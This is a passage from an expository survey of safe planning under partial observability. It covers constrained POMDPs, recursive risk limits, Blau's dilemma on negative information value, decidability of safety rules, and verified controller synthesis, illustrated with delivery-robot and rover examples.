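Ho and colleagues work out the best policy for a simplified version of this cave. A rover that commits to B at the start earns 10, at an expected cost of 5. A rover that heads for A and enters it after either report earns 12 at the same expected cost, and no permitted policy earns more. In half of all runs, the rover following this best policy receives a report of rocks. Tunnel A is then 80% likely to be rocky, and entering it has an expected cost of 8. The rover enters anyway, even though it could still switch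 to B and stay within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". The rule permits it because the low cost after a clear report offsets the high cost after a report of rocks.

An ordinary POMDP always has a best policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained POMDP may not. Suppose the delivery robot's camera is broken, someone is behind the corner with probability 0.1, and the risk limit is 0.05. The best policy is to toss a fair coin and drive on only if it lands heads. The overall risk is exactly 0.05, but the risk is 0.1 whenever the coin lands heads.

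### Plans that fail when the agent replans

Planning programs usually rely on Richard Bellman's principle that if a plan is the best one from the start, what remains of it after a few steps is the best plan from that point. A program can therefore work backward, find the best action for each later belief separately and combine the results.

This principle fails in the cave. The best plan made at the start includes entering A after a report of rocks. But a program that replans after the report, with the same limit of 5, rejects A because its expected cost is now 8. Evaluating this branch also requires knowing what the rover would have done after a clear report, because only the cost of 2 on that branch brings the average down to 5. Shields for the robot in the lift failed for the same reason.

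Many robots replan at every step, so the mismatch affects how they perform. When Ho and colleagues had a standard planner replan in the simplified cave, it stayed within the limit but earned only 6.12 on average, because it headed for A and then turned away whenever the sensor reported rocks. A planner that accounted for later replanning would have chosen B at the start and earned 10.

### The same inconsistency with a visible state

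The failure also occurs in MDPs, where the agent always sees the state, as Haviv (1996) found in *On constrained Markov decision processes*. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example with numbers. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over runs. With probability 0.5, it lands in a region where it will spend 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it chooses between an option that pays $20 a step but puts it in bad states 10% of the time and a safer option that pays $10.

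An agent that started at the fork would take the $20 road, because its 10% risk is below the 12.5% limit. An agent that started earlier can't, because its average also includes the 20% risk it would have faced with worse luck, which makes the average 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%. At the fork it can accept a risk of only 5%, since 0.5 × (20% + 5%) = 12.5%.

Averaging can also loosen a limit. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person who may win a lottery has to keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%. If they lose and live modestly, the share is 20%, which leaves 10 percentage points unused. The limit that applies if they win rises by this unused amount times the odds against winning. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, it rises by 0.1 × 999 = 99.9. No share of time can exceed 1, so a winner may squander everything without breaking the rule.

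Haviv recommends applying the limit to every run instead of the average. But no policy can meet that limit in his own example, because half of all runs end in the 20% region. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what a decision can still affect. This exempts the 20% region, and the agent may take the $20 road.

The inconsistency therefore comes from averaging, and hidden states add more branches to average over because each possible observation starts a new one. A better sensor wouldn't solve the problem in the cave example. Even if the sensor never erred, a rover that always entered A would have a cost of 10 in half of all runs and 0 in the others, so the average would still be 5.

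### A limit after every history

Ho and colleagues repair the model by applying the limit again after every history the policy can produce. The agent has an allowance that starts at ℓ. After each action, the agent subtracts the action's cost, averaged over its belief, and divides the result by γ. After every history, the expected cost of the rest of the policy must not exceed the current allowance. Wachi and colleagues update the allowance the same way when the state is visible, but use actual costs.

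In the cave, receiving a report costs nothing, so the allowance is still 5 after a report of rocks. Entering A would cost 8 on average, so the rule forbids it. Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the allowance together as the state. Random choices no longer help either, because the history includes the action that a coin toss selected. Every action the agent might take therefore has to meet the limit by itself, and the agent can take the best one.

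The allowance counts the cost the agent expected when it acted, not the actual cost. A rover that enters a tunnel with a 20% chance of rocks uses up 2 units of its allowance, whether or not it meets rocks. Some unlucky runs will therefore exceed the limit. Haviv's stricter rule, which applies to every run, would keep the rover out of any tunnel that might be rocky. Even the milder rule is impossible to satisfy if an unlucky observation that the agent can't avoid would leave it with no action that fits within its remaining allowance.

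Ho and colleagues compared their planner, ARCS, with several planners for ordinary constrained POMDPs. They tested the planners on the simplified cave, a larger cave called Tunnels, a version of the two-door tiger problem, and three sizes of RockSample, a task in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. They counted a run as a violation if the allowance fell below zero. The table compares ARCS with CGCP, a planner that comes close to the best policy under the average limit, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step.

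| Problem | CGCP: violations; reward | CGCP with replanning: violations; reward | ARCS: violations; reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51%; 12.00 | 0%; 6.12 | 0%; 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75%; −1.69 | 14%; −2.98 | 0%; −5.75 |
| RockSample, small | 51%; 10.43 | 78%; 1.68 | 0%; 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 41%; 11.98 | 18%; 9.64 | 0%; 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 36%; 10.78 | 20%; 11.17 | 0%; 6.61 |
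| Tunnels | 50%; 1.61 | 31%; 1.22 | 0%; 1.03 |

CGCP's average costs were below the limit or very close to it, yet 36% to 75% of its runs violated the limit that ARCS satisfied. In Tunnels, CGCP sent the rover into the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even when the sensor reported rocks there. Replanning usually reduced violations, but in the small RockSample problem it increased them and eliminated most of the reward.

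ARCS earned 36% to 39% less reward than CGCP on the small and large RockSample problems and on Tunnels. Its reward was competitive on the medium RockSample problem, though Ho and colleagues describe its rewards as generally competitive. Part of the loss probably comes from a slower search rather than the stricter rule. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it had no effect, ARCS earned 15.3 on the medium RockSample problem after 1,000 seconds, while a planner for ordinary POMDPs earned 24.0.

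### When looking is punished

Applying a limit at every belief can discourage an agent from gathering information. Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for driving past the blind corner and 0 for waiting. At every belief, the probability that it will hit someone must be at most 0.1.

If the robot doesn't take a reading, the probability that someone is there is exactly 0.1, so it may always drive and earns 1. If it takes a reading first, it may drive after "clear", which has probability 0.82, but must stop after "occupied", because the probability that someone is there is then 0.5. It earns 0.82 on average.

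If the rule permits random choices, the robot can also drive after "occupied" with probability 0.2, which meets the limit because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This raises its average reward to 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.856. If it can instead take unlimited further readings and drive once the probability has fallen back to 0.1, it earns 0.92. All of these are less than the 1 it earns without readings, so a robot that maximizes reward under this rule will leave its camera off, even though readings carry no penalty.

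This makes the corner more dangerous. A robot that looks once and stops after "occupied" hits someone at one corner in 100, but a robot that never looks hits someone at one corner in ten.

A limit of 0.05 has the opposite effect. Driving without looking now breaks the rule, so the robot has to take a reading before it can drive with certainty. The next table gives the highest average reward under each rule if the robot may make random choices and take at most one reading:

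| When the limit applies | Limit | Reward without looking | Reward with one reading | Risk of a hit with one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start only | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| At the start only | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| At every belief | 0.1 | 1 | 0.856 | 0.028 |
| At every belief | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.838 | 0.019 |

When the limit applies only at the start, a sensor reading that carries no penalty never lowers the reward the robot can achieve, because the robot can ignore it. Under an absolute rule, such readings do no harm either, since ruling out states can't make a safe policy unsafe. A reading can be a disadvantage when the limit applies again after it, because it could raise the risk of a currently allowed action above the limit.

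The recursive limit of Ho and colleagues has the same side effect. A rover that could switch off its sensor would be allowed to enter tunnel A, because its expected cost would be exactly 5, which is within the limit. If the sensor is on and reports rocks, the rover has to turn away.

A designer can prevent this by setting the limit below the initial probability, as with the limit of 0.05. The designer can also make the reading automatic, so that the robot can't skip it. This is harder if the robot controls where its camera points or how close it goes to the corner before deciding.

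### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers encountered this problem in the 1970s while working on chance-constrained programming, a method of finding the best plan whose probability of breaking a requirement stays below a limit. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, calculated the value of information under such a limit.

The value of information is how much it raises the expected reward. Decision theorists distinguish the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) from the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the value of information from an imperfect source such as the robot's camera. Normally, neither is negative, because a decision-maker can ignore free information, and EVPI is at least as large as EVSI. In Blau's example, 0 > EVSI > EVPI, so information lowered the expected reward, and perfect information lowered it more than imperfect information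 did.

The robot reproduces this pattern if its camera is poor enough. Suppose the limit of 0.1 applies at every belief and the robot can choose randomly. With a perfect camera, it drives at every empty corner, which is nine in ten, and at an occupied corner with probability 0.1. It earns 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, so perfect information is worth −0.09. A camera that is right only 55% of the time reports "clear" with probability 0.54. After it reports "occupied", the probability that someone is there is about 0.12, so the robot may drive 84% of the time. It earns 0.925, so this camera's readings are worth −0.075.

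If the robot can't make random choices, even an almost useless reading can greatly reduce its reward. Suppose the camera is right 50.1% of the time. A report of "occupied" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.1004, just above the limit. The robot then has to stop at about half of all corners, and its reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

Pozzi, Malings and Minca explain that free data can hurt a risk-neutral agent when an outside rule restricts its actions according to what it believes, as some regulations do. Without such a rule, free data never hurt the agent, and data that could hardly change its belief are worth almost nothing. Neither principle holds under the rule. For example, a manager who must order repairs once the estimated probability of failure passes a threshold may prefer not to inspect.

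Researchers argued about Blau's result for more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, separated the negative values from the reversed order and complained that Blau had only sketched the wider conflict he saw between Bayesian decision theory and classical statistics. Jagannathan later recast a chance-constrained problem as one of maximizing a utility function, which removed the anomalies. LaValle's *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) objected that the new problem was not equivalent to the original and so did not refute Blau's example. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used Jagannathan's numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance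 constraint.

The robot example supports LaValle's objection. If a penalty of 10 for each hit replaces the limit, driving has an expected value of 1 − 10p when someone is there with probability p, which is zero at p = 0.1. The robot may then drive without looking, and if it looks, it drives after "clear" and stops after "occupied", just as it does under the limit without random choices. But driving without looking is now worth 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, and looking first is worth 0.82 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.72. The reading therefore adds 0.72 under the penalty, whereas it lowered the value by 0.18 under the limit.

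The two values differ because, under the penalty, the robot gains from each hit that looking prevents. Under the limit, the robot earns reward only for completed drives. Reducing its risk from 0.1 to 0.01 adds no reward, since the limit allows both, but the robot loses a drive each time the camera reports "occupied".

*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* goes further, concluding that the whole method is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Blau's example supports only the narrower conclusion that a probability limit is a poor guide to how much information to gather. Such a limit can still work well for choosing among actions when the information is fixed. A designer could keep the limit and add a penalty for each hit, so that the robot has a reason to look even when the limit permits driving blind.

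### Carrying risk forward along a history

A planner that enforces a risk limit over a whole run has to combine the risks of successive steps. Let r(b) be the probability, under belief b, that the current state is unsafe. For a fixed policy, the probability ρ(b) of any violation from now on is

ρ(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ_o Pr(o | safe now) ρ(b_o)

The belief b_o is the belief after observation o, given that the current state was safe. The planner therefore removes the unsafe states from the current belief and rescales the remaining probabilities before computing b_o. Otherwise, it would count a run with two violations twice.

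In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) object to carrying forward only the safe part because the planner then predicts one set of observation probabilities for the safety rule and another for the reward, which complicates the calculation.

Suppose the delivery robot must pass two corners. With probability 0.1, a queue of people stretches past both corners, and otherwise both are empty. The robot has no bump sensor, so it can't detect when it brushes against someone. It drives past the first corner without taking a reading, then takes one at the second.

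The safe part of the belief includes only runs in which the robot hit nobody at the first corner. In those runs there is no queue, so the second corner must be empty. The full belief still gives the queue a probability of 0.1. The two calculations therefore lead to different predictions:

| | Safe part only | Full belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the camera reports "occupied" | 0.10 | 0.18 |
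| Probability that someone is there after "occupied" | 0 | 0.5 |

Using only the safe part of the belief, the second corner adds no risk, and the risk for the whole run is 0.1. This is the correct probability that the robot hits anyone at all. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether to drive past the second corner after a report of "occupied", because the robot may well hit a second person there. The difference disappears if the run ends at the first hit or if the robot always notices a hit. Otherwise, a designer who cares about later victims needs the full belief or a limit on the expected number of hits.

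Zhitnikov and Indelman also object that a limit applied only at the start averages over all future observations, so a planner can't distinguish a policy with moderate risk after every observation from one with very high risk after a few. Some early planners for robots with normally distributed errors computed the collision probability from the planned actions alone, as if the robot would receive no observations along the way. A later planner, RAO*, partly solves the averaging problem by enforcing the limit again at each belief before the end of the plan. But its quick test for discarding actions can miss some that break the limit, so the planner has to check the remaining actions again.

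Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a rule with two thresholds. One sets how safe the robot must be at each belief along a possible future, and the other sets the share ε of futures that may fall short. For example, a designer could require that in at least 95% of futures, the robot always has a probability of at least 0.9 of being in a safe state. The safety measure could instead be the conditional value at risk of the robot's distance from the safe region, which accounts for how far the robot might intrude into an obstacle.

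At a single blind corner, this rule rejects a robot that looks and then drives regardless of what it sees, because 18% of its futures contain a belief with a safety probability of only 0.5. A rule that limits only the average would accept this robot, since its average safety probability is 0.9. But this rule still accepts a robot that always drives without looking, because its safety probability is 0.9 in every future. The rule therefore rejects self-destructive behavior that averaging hides, but leaves the incentive to keep the camera off.

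In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), Zhitnikov and Indelman apply the rule both before and after each new observation. The earlier check matters if the robot has a bump sensor, because only the belief after the action but before the sensor's response reflects the risk the robot took. Once the sensor has responded, the robot may be certain that it has hit someone or certain that it hasn't.

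They also criticize planners that enforce a limit only at the start of each planning session. Such a planner doesn't account for applying the limit again in the next session, so the future it plans for differs from what the robot will do. They say the recursive limits of Ho and colleagues solve this problem.

Their own planner builds a tree of possible actions and observations and removes unsafe actions as the tree grows. It also removes those actions from its reward estimates, so a branch isn't rated highly because of an action the robot isn't allowed to take. Several competing planners guarantee the limit only if they can search forever. This one can stop at any time and return an action that is safe according to the tree built so far. Since the tree covers only a sample of possible observations, the guarantee may not extend to observations that aren't yet in the tree.

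### Reaching a goal as well as avoiding harm

Some problems give the robot a reason to look even without a penalty for harm. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, study a robot that has to satisfy two conditions. At some time t, it must be in its goal region with high probability, and it must avoid unsafe states throughout a period T:

Pr(x_t ∈ goal) ≥ 1 − δ_g for some t

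Pr(x_t is safe for all t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ_a

A robot that doesn't know where it is can't meet the first condition, because its belief about its position is spread too widely to fit inside the goal region. It therefore has to gather information, even without a separate reward for doing so. This works only if the missing information concerns the goal. At the blind corner, the robot knows where it is and can tell when it has passed the corner, so the first condition wouldn't make it use its camera.

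Vahs and colleagues represent the belief by a large number of particles, each a possible state of the robot, and use three controllers. The first steers the average of the particles towards the goal. The second steers the robot to places where measurements will narrow down its position. It measures the remaining uncertainty by using conformal prediction to find the radius around the average that contains the true position with a chosen probability. They trained this second controller by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing the radius quickly. The third is a safety filter, which changes the planned movement as little as possible to keep the robot safe.

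With 1,000 particles and a permitted risk of 5% between two measurements, the filter protects only the 951 that have stayed furthest from danger. It applies a reciprocal barrier function to each, the kind whose guarantee So, Clark and Fan confirmed. It also records how close each particle has come to danger since the last measurement, so the 5% limit covers the whole interval, not just each separate moment.

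The guarantee weakens over many intervals in the same way as the step-by-step guarantee of Mestres, Werner and colleagues, so a 5% limit over 100 measurements again allows a risk of only about 0.05% per interval. The filter then needs at least 1,950 particles, and with exactly 1,950 it must keep every particle safe. The paper gives the risk per interval as 1 − δ_a^(1/M) for M measurements, which must be a mistake, because it would allow about 3% per interval and guarantee safety over all 100 measurements with a probability of only 5%.

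In some of the test problems, gathering information is dangerous. In one, a robot starts at an unknown point on a line and must stop near the centre, but its sensor is most accurate at the edge of the unsafe region. In another, the robot can locate itself only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues also ran the method on a real space-robotics platform that detected such impacts. They report that the method was safer and completed more tasks than existing planners for constrained POMDPs. The controllers can still conflict. If the filter keeps blocking the movements that would reduce the robot's uncertainty, the robot may get stuck. The program then tries a different information-gathering movement, but there is no guarantee that any will succeed.

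The safety bound for the whole period also assumes that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Suppose the limit is 5% and 4% of the particles lie beyond the edge of a platform. If the next reading is 24 times as likely for those particles as for the others, the probability that the robot is beyond the edge rises to 50%. Vahs and colleagues did not observe such a case in their simulations or experiments. But a robot's belief before a measurement is the average of its possible beliefs afterwards, so if some readings would lower the estimated danger, others must raise it.

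## What can be decided by computation

A designer who sets a safety rule needs to know whether any policy can meet it. Computer scientists classify such questions by how hard they are to answer. A question is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer, however long that takes. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as the square or the cube. A question is EXPTIME-complete if it is among the hardest that a program can answer in exponential time, so no polynomial-time program can answer it.

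### Visible states

If the agent sees the state, a program can check both absolute rules and risk limits in polynomial time. For an absolute rule, the program only has to run the backward marking that produces a shield. Each round marks at least one new state or ends the calculation, so the marking takes at most n rounds in a model with n states.

For a risk limit, the program computes the smallest achievable probability x(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state s. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) treats it as well known that a linear program, which maximizes a sum under linear inequalities, finds these values in polynomial time:

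maximize Σ_s x(s), subject to

x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe

x(s) = 0 if the agent can avoid all unsafe states with certainty from s

x(s) ≤ Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) x(s′) for every other state s and every action a

In the three-corner example, the robot can take a shortcut or a detour at each of the first two corners. The last corner gives x₃ ≤ 0.1. At the second, the detour gives x₂ ≤ x₃ and the shortcut gives x₂ ≤ 0.1 + 0.9x₃. At the first, the detour gives x₁ ≤ x₂ and the shortcut gives x₁ ≤ 0.1 + 0.9x₂. The largest values that satisfy all these inequalities are x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 0.1, so some policy meets a limit of 0.2 but none meets a limit of 0.05.

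The states with x(s) = 0 have to be found before the program is solved. For the slipping robot, driving past gives the constraint x ≤ 0.01, and waiting gives x ≤ x, which is always true and so doesn't limit x. Without this step, maximizing x would return 0.01, although a robot that waits forever has no risk. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) avoids the problem by assuming that no policy can postpone the end of a run forever.

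### From n states to 2^n supports

Deciding absolute safety is EXPTIME-complete when states are hidden. The standard method, the subset construction, lists the belief supports and works backward to mark the losing ones, as in the wide corridor.

Suppose the delivery robot is on a platform with three cells in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from west to east, and a staircase beyond cell 3. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. A move west always succeeds, except that a wall stops the robot in cell 1. The robot has no sensors. The program lists every support and where each action leads:

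| Support | After a move east | After a move west |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | {1, 2} | {1} |
| {2} | {2, 3} | {1} |
| {3} | May fall | {2} |
| {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | {1} |
| {1, 3} | May fall | {1, 2} |
| {2, 3} | May fall | {1, 2} |
| {1, 2, 3} | May fall | {1, 2} |

A robot that starts in cell 1 may move east twice. Its support is then {1, 2, 3}, and it has to go back west before it can move east again. If it could detect a doormat in cell 3, the program would split each new set by observation, so a move east from {1, 2} would lead to either {1, 2} or {3}.

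With 300 cells, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ supports. The search that Junges and colleagues use avoids listing most of them, but no program is fast on every model. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) takes this lower bound on running time from games in which an opponent chooses the outcomes. The bound carries over because an absolute rule treats every possible outcome alike, so it doesn't matter whether chance or an opponent picks it.

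The policy itself may also need an enormous memory. In an example from the same paper, the agent lands at the start of one of several loops, whose lengths are the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. It can't tell which loop it is in. At the end of loop i, action i causes a violation. A reset action is safe only at the end of a loop. The agent can stay safe by counting its steps and choosing a numbered action whose loop would not end at that step. With loops of length 2, 3 and 5, this works until step 30, when every loop is at its end and only the reset is safe. The agent therefore needs 30 memory states for loops with 10 states in total. With the first ten primes, the loops have 129 states and the agent needs about 6.5 billion memory states.

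Most of this memory is for events that almost never happen. At each step, the agent has an even chance of returning to the starting point, and it can see when it has returned, so its count begins again. In the three-loop version, it reaches step 30 without returning about twice in a billion attempts, but an absolute rule must hold in those attempts too.

### Why a risk limit is undecidable

Over an unlimited period, a risk limit is much harder to check than an absolute rule, even though it looks more lenient. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no program can always determine whether a POMDP has a policy that meets a given probability threshold. Their result covers models in which the agent has to avoid certain states.

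The proof uses probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton reads a string of symbols, changes state at random after each one, and then accepts or rejects the string. It amounts to a POMDP without observations, with the symbols as actions. Since the agent learns nothing as it acts, a policy is a fixed string of actions. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a short proof that no program can decide whether an automaton accepts some string with at least a given probability.

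He starts from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle known to be undecidable. Each tile has one string on top and another on the bottom, and there are unlimited copies of each tile. The question is whether some row of tiles reads the same on top and bottom. For example, if the tiles are 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, placing tiles 1, 3, 2, 3 in a row is a solution, because both lines read 101110011.

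An automaton can turn a string of binary digits into a probability. At each digit it stops with probability ½, accepting if the digit is 1 and rejecting if it is 0. It accepts 101 with probability ½ + ⅛ = 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary.

Now let the agent choose tiles one at a time. The automaton tosses a coin at the start to decide which line to read. If it reads the bottom line, it swaps accepting and rejecting. Let t and b be the binary values of the top and bottom lines. The automaton accepts with probability

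x = ½t + ½(1 − b)

This probability is exactly ½ when t = b, which happens only if the lines match (Fijalkow adjusts the construction slightly to handle zeros at the end). A second automaton runs two copies of this one and accepts if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. If each copy accepts with probability x, the second automaton accepts with probability x(1 − x), which is ¼ if the lines match and less if they don't. A program that could decide whether some string is accepted with probability at least ¼ could therefore solve every tile puzzle, which no program can do.

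*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) adds a tiny bonus that puts matching lines strictly above a threshold λ and leaves all others strictly below it. The automaton becomes a safety problem if we add a "stop" action that leads to a safe state when the automaton accepts and to a collision otherwise. To keep the agent from putting off the stop forever, every other action ends the run with probability ½, and a run that ends this way is safe with probability λ. The agent can then stay safe with probability above λ only if the puzzle has a solution.

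The difficulty comes from the exact probabilities in a belief, whose digits can store strings of any length. The row 1, 3 has 1011 on top and 10111 on the bottom, and the automaton accepts it with probability 0.24976, just below ¼. If the top and bottom strings first differ at the hundredth digit, the probability is within 10⁻⁶⁰ of ¼, so no fixed precision is enough for every row. Absolute safety remains decidable because a belief support leaves out these digits.

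Rote's undecidability result holds even for a single automaton with seven states, in which only the initial probabilities vary. Approximation doesn't help in general either, because Fijalkow proves that no program can reliably distinguish automata whose best acceptance probability is 1, or arbitrarily close to it, from those where it is at most ½.

### A search that may never end

Whether any policy stays safe forever with probability above α is undecidable, but a program can still find such a policy when one exists. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, prove that if any policy meets this threshold, then so does one with finite memory. The program can therefore try finite controllers in order of size and check each in polynomial time, because a POMDP with a fixed controller is a finite random process. If no such policy exists, the search runs forever,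 as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out for probabilistic planning in general.

The proof connects risk limits to the winning beliefs of the absolute rule. Chakraborty and colleagues show that an agent that never reaches a winning belief has zero probability of staying safe forever. A policy that stays safe with probability above α must therefore reach a winning belief with probability above α within some finite number of steps d. The finite-memory policy copies this policy for up to d steps and switches to an absolutely safe policy once it reaches a winning belief. An agent can therefore meet a risk limit over unlimited time only by taking its risks on the way to a winning belief, from which it can obey the absolute rule.

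### Rules about the long run

Some rules concern what happens infinitely often. A robot may have to keep returning to its charger (a Büchi rule), or it may commit violations at first as long as they eventually stop for good (a coBüchi rule). Parity rules combine such requirements. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, examined what changes if the agent may use only finite memory. The table combines their results with those for visible states:

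| Rule | Visible states, probability one | Hidden states, probability one, any memory | Hidden states, probability one, finite memory | Hidden states, probability above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reach an unsafe state | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Reach a goal | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Return to the charger forever | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
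| Eventually stop all violations | Polynomial time | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Parity rules in general | Polynomial time | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

Restricting policies to finite memory helps in the last two rows, and it excludes no real controller, since all real controllers have finite memory. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol prove that if any finite-memory policy meets a parity rule with probability one, then some policy with at most 2^(3dn) memory states does too, where n is the number of states and d is the number of priority levels in the rule. No such bound exists for probability thresholds, so threshold problems stay undecidable even with finite memory.

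A requirement between the absolute rule and the threshold is that the agent can bring its risk of entering an unsafe state as close to zero as the designer likes. Deciding whether the agent can do this is EXPTIME-complete, but deciding whether it can reach a goal with probability as close to one as desired is undecidable.

The belief support is all the memory an agent needs for absolute safety, but it isn't enough for the rule that violations eventually stop. In an example from Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, an agent moves among six states that look identical, two of which count as violations. All six states remain possible whatever the agent does, so a policy based only on the support has to treat every step alike. It can always choose action a, always choose b, or pick between them at random with fixed odds. Under each of these policies, the agent keeps returning to the bad states. If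 it alternates between a and b, it eventually enters a pair of good states and stays there. Alternating requires one bit of memory beyond the support, to record which action comes next.

A support also doesn't show how unlikely a state has become. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to a machine that breaks permanently with probability ½ each day and gives no signal. After n days, the probability that it still works is 2⁻ⁿ, but the support of the belief is still {working, broken}. If an analysis approved any support containing a good state, its result would be that the machine works forever, although the machine is certain to break.

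### Models that sometimes reveal the state

Since 2013, researchers have found classes of POMDPs in which more is decidable. In the class studied by Belly and colleagues, the agent is certain to learn its exact state infinitely often, whatever it does, for example because the system occasionally resets and reveals its state. Analyzing the supports then gives the right answer for both Büchi and coBüchi rules, and deciding whether some policy meets such a rule with probability one is EXPTIME-complete.

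*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger condition, that every visit to a state has some chance of revealing it. A program can then approximate the highest achievable probability of satisfying any parity rule, to any chosen accuracy, in exponential time. The approximation is enough to decide whether an agent can meet a 5% risk limit, unless the lowest achievable risk is almost exactly 5%. A beacon that identifies the robot's full state one time in a thousand would satisfy the condition, but the camera that is right 90% of the time doesn't, because none of its readings is conclusive. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) studies the probability of reaching a goal in another restricted class.

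The general problem remains undecidable. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves this again, by encoding a simple computer with two counters, for the case where the agent always receives the same observation and the threshold is fixed in advance.

### What a designer can still compute

The easiest way to make a safety constraint decidable is to limit the period it covers. Over 100 steps, an agent has finitely many possible histories, so a program could in principle decide whether a 5% limit can be met by comparing every deterministic policy. However, even two possible observations per step allow about 10³⁰ observation sequences. Fixing the size of the controller's memory also helps, because there are only finitely many deterministic controllers of a given size to check.

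Most practical planners instead sample possible futures and choose an action that does well in them. They handle large models but can't guarantee in advance that the risk will stay below a limit. Chakraborty and colleagues combine sampling with an exact check in a program called CPLUS. It queries a sampling planner, DESPOT, for actions after various histories, and uses an automata-learning method to generalize them into a small controller. The model checker Storm then computes the controller's exact risk. If the risk is too high, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs. CPLUS searches those runs for a point where the controller's action differs from DESPOT's, corrects the controller and repeats the check.

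In a small example, a robot sees only the colour of its grid cell and must stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right and has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, of leaving the grid within four moves. After one correction, CPLUS finds a controller with four memory states that stays safe with probability 0.729.

Any controller that CPLUS returns meets the limit in the model, even if DESPOT's advice was poor. The program is certain to finish only if DESPOT follows a finite-memory policy that meets the limit with a little to spare. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it with Storm's own planner, which explores beliefs one by one, and with PAYNT, which searches through controllers of increasing size:

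| Task | Required probability | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid holes, five 20 × 20 grids | 0.2 | 5 solved, 7 s on average | 5 solved, 0.01 s | None solved |
| Avoid holes, same grids | 0.5 | None solved | 4 solved, 0.01 s | None solved |
| Go right 50 times, then down | 0.99 | Solved, 139 s | Not solved | Solved, 1 s |
| Name the card missing from a deck of five | 0.5 | Solved, 45 s | Not solved | Solved, 8 s |
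| Name the duplicated card in a deck of five | 0.5 | Not solved | Not solved | Solved, 93 s |

PAYNT does well when a tiny controller is enough, as in the grids, but fails when the controller has to count 50 moves. Storm fails on the grids because the number of beliefs the robot can reach keeps growing, and Storm can't guarantee safety from the beliefs where it stops exploring. CPLUS solved some tasks of both kinds, but in each of these comparisons at least one of the older programs did as well or better. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running CPLUS alongside the older programs.

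## Learning a safe policy when the probabilities are unknown

A delivery robot could estimate an unknown wheel-slip rate by driving past people and counting how often it hits them. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, it would need roughly 1,500 passes and would hit about 15 people. It could practise in an empty corridor instead, but the designer would then have to assume that the wheels slip equally often in both places.

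A learning method can therefore aim for a final policy that obeys the rule, or it can also require the agent to obey the rule while learning, as it tries actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. The shielded agents of Carr and colleagues were safe both during and after learning, but their designer had supplied a list of possible transitions, and the rule ignored probabilities. Such a list is not enough to enforce a risk limit, because whether a policy meets the limit depends on the probabilities the agent is trying to learn. Most of the methods below aim only at safety after learning.

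Hidden states make it harder to estimate probabilities by counting. At the blind corner, the camera reports "occupied" 18% of the time. That rate fits equally well with a corner that is occupied 10% of the time and a camera that is right 90% of the time, or with a corner that is always empty and a camera that is right 82% of the time. Driving on after an "occupied" reading would hit someone half the time in the first case and never in the second. Taking two readings at each corner would help distinguish the cases, because both readings would be "occupied" at 9% of corners in the first case and 3% in the second. In general, though, the number of observations an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

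### A window in place of the whole history

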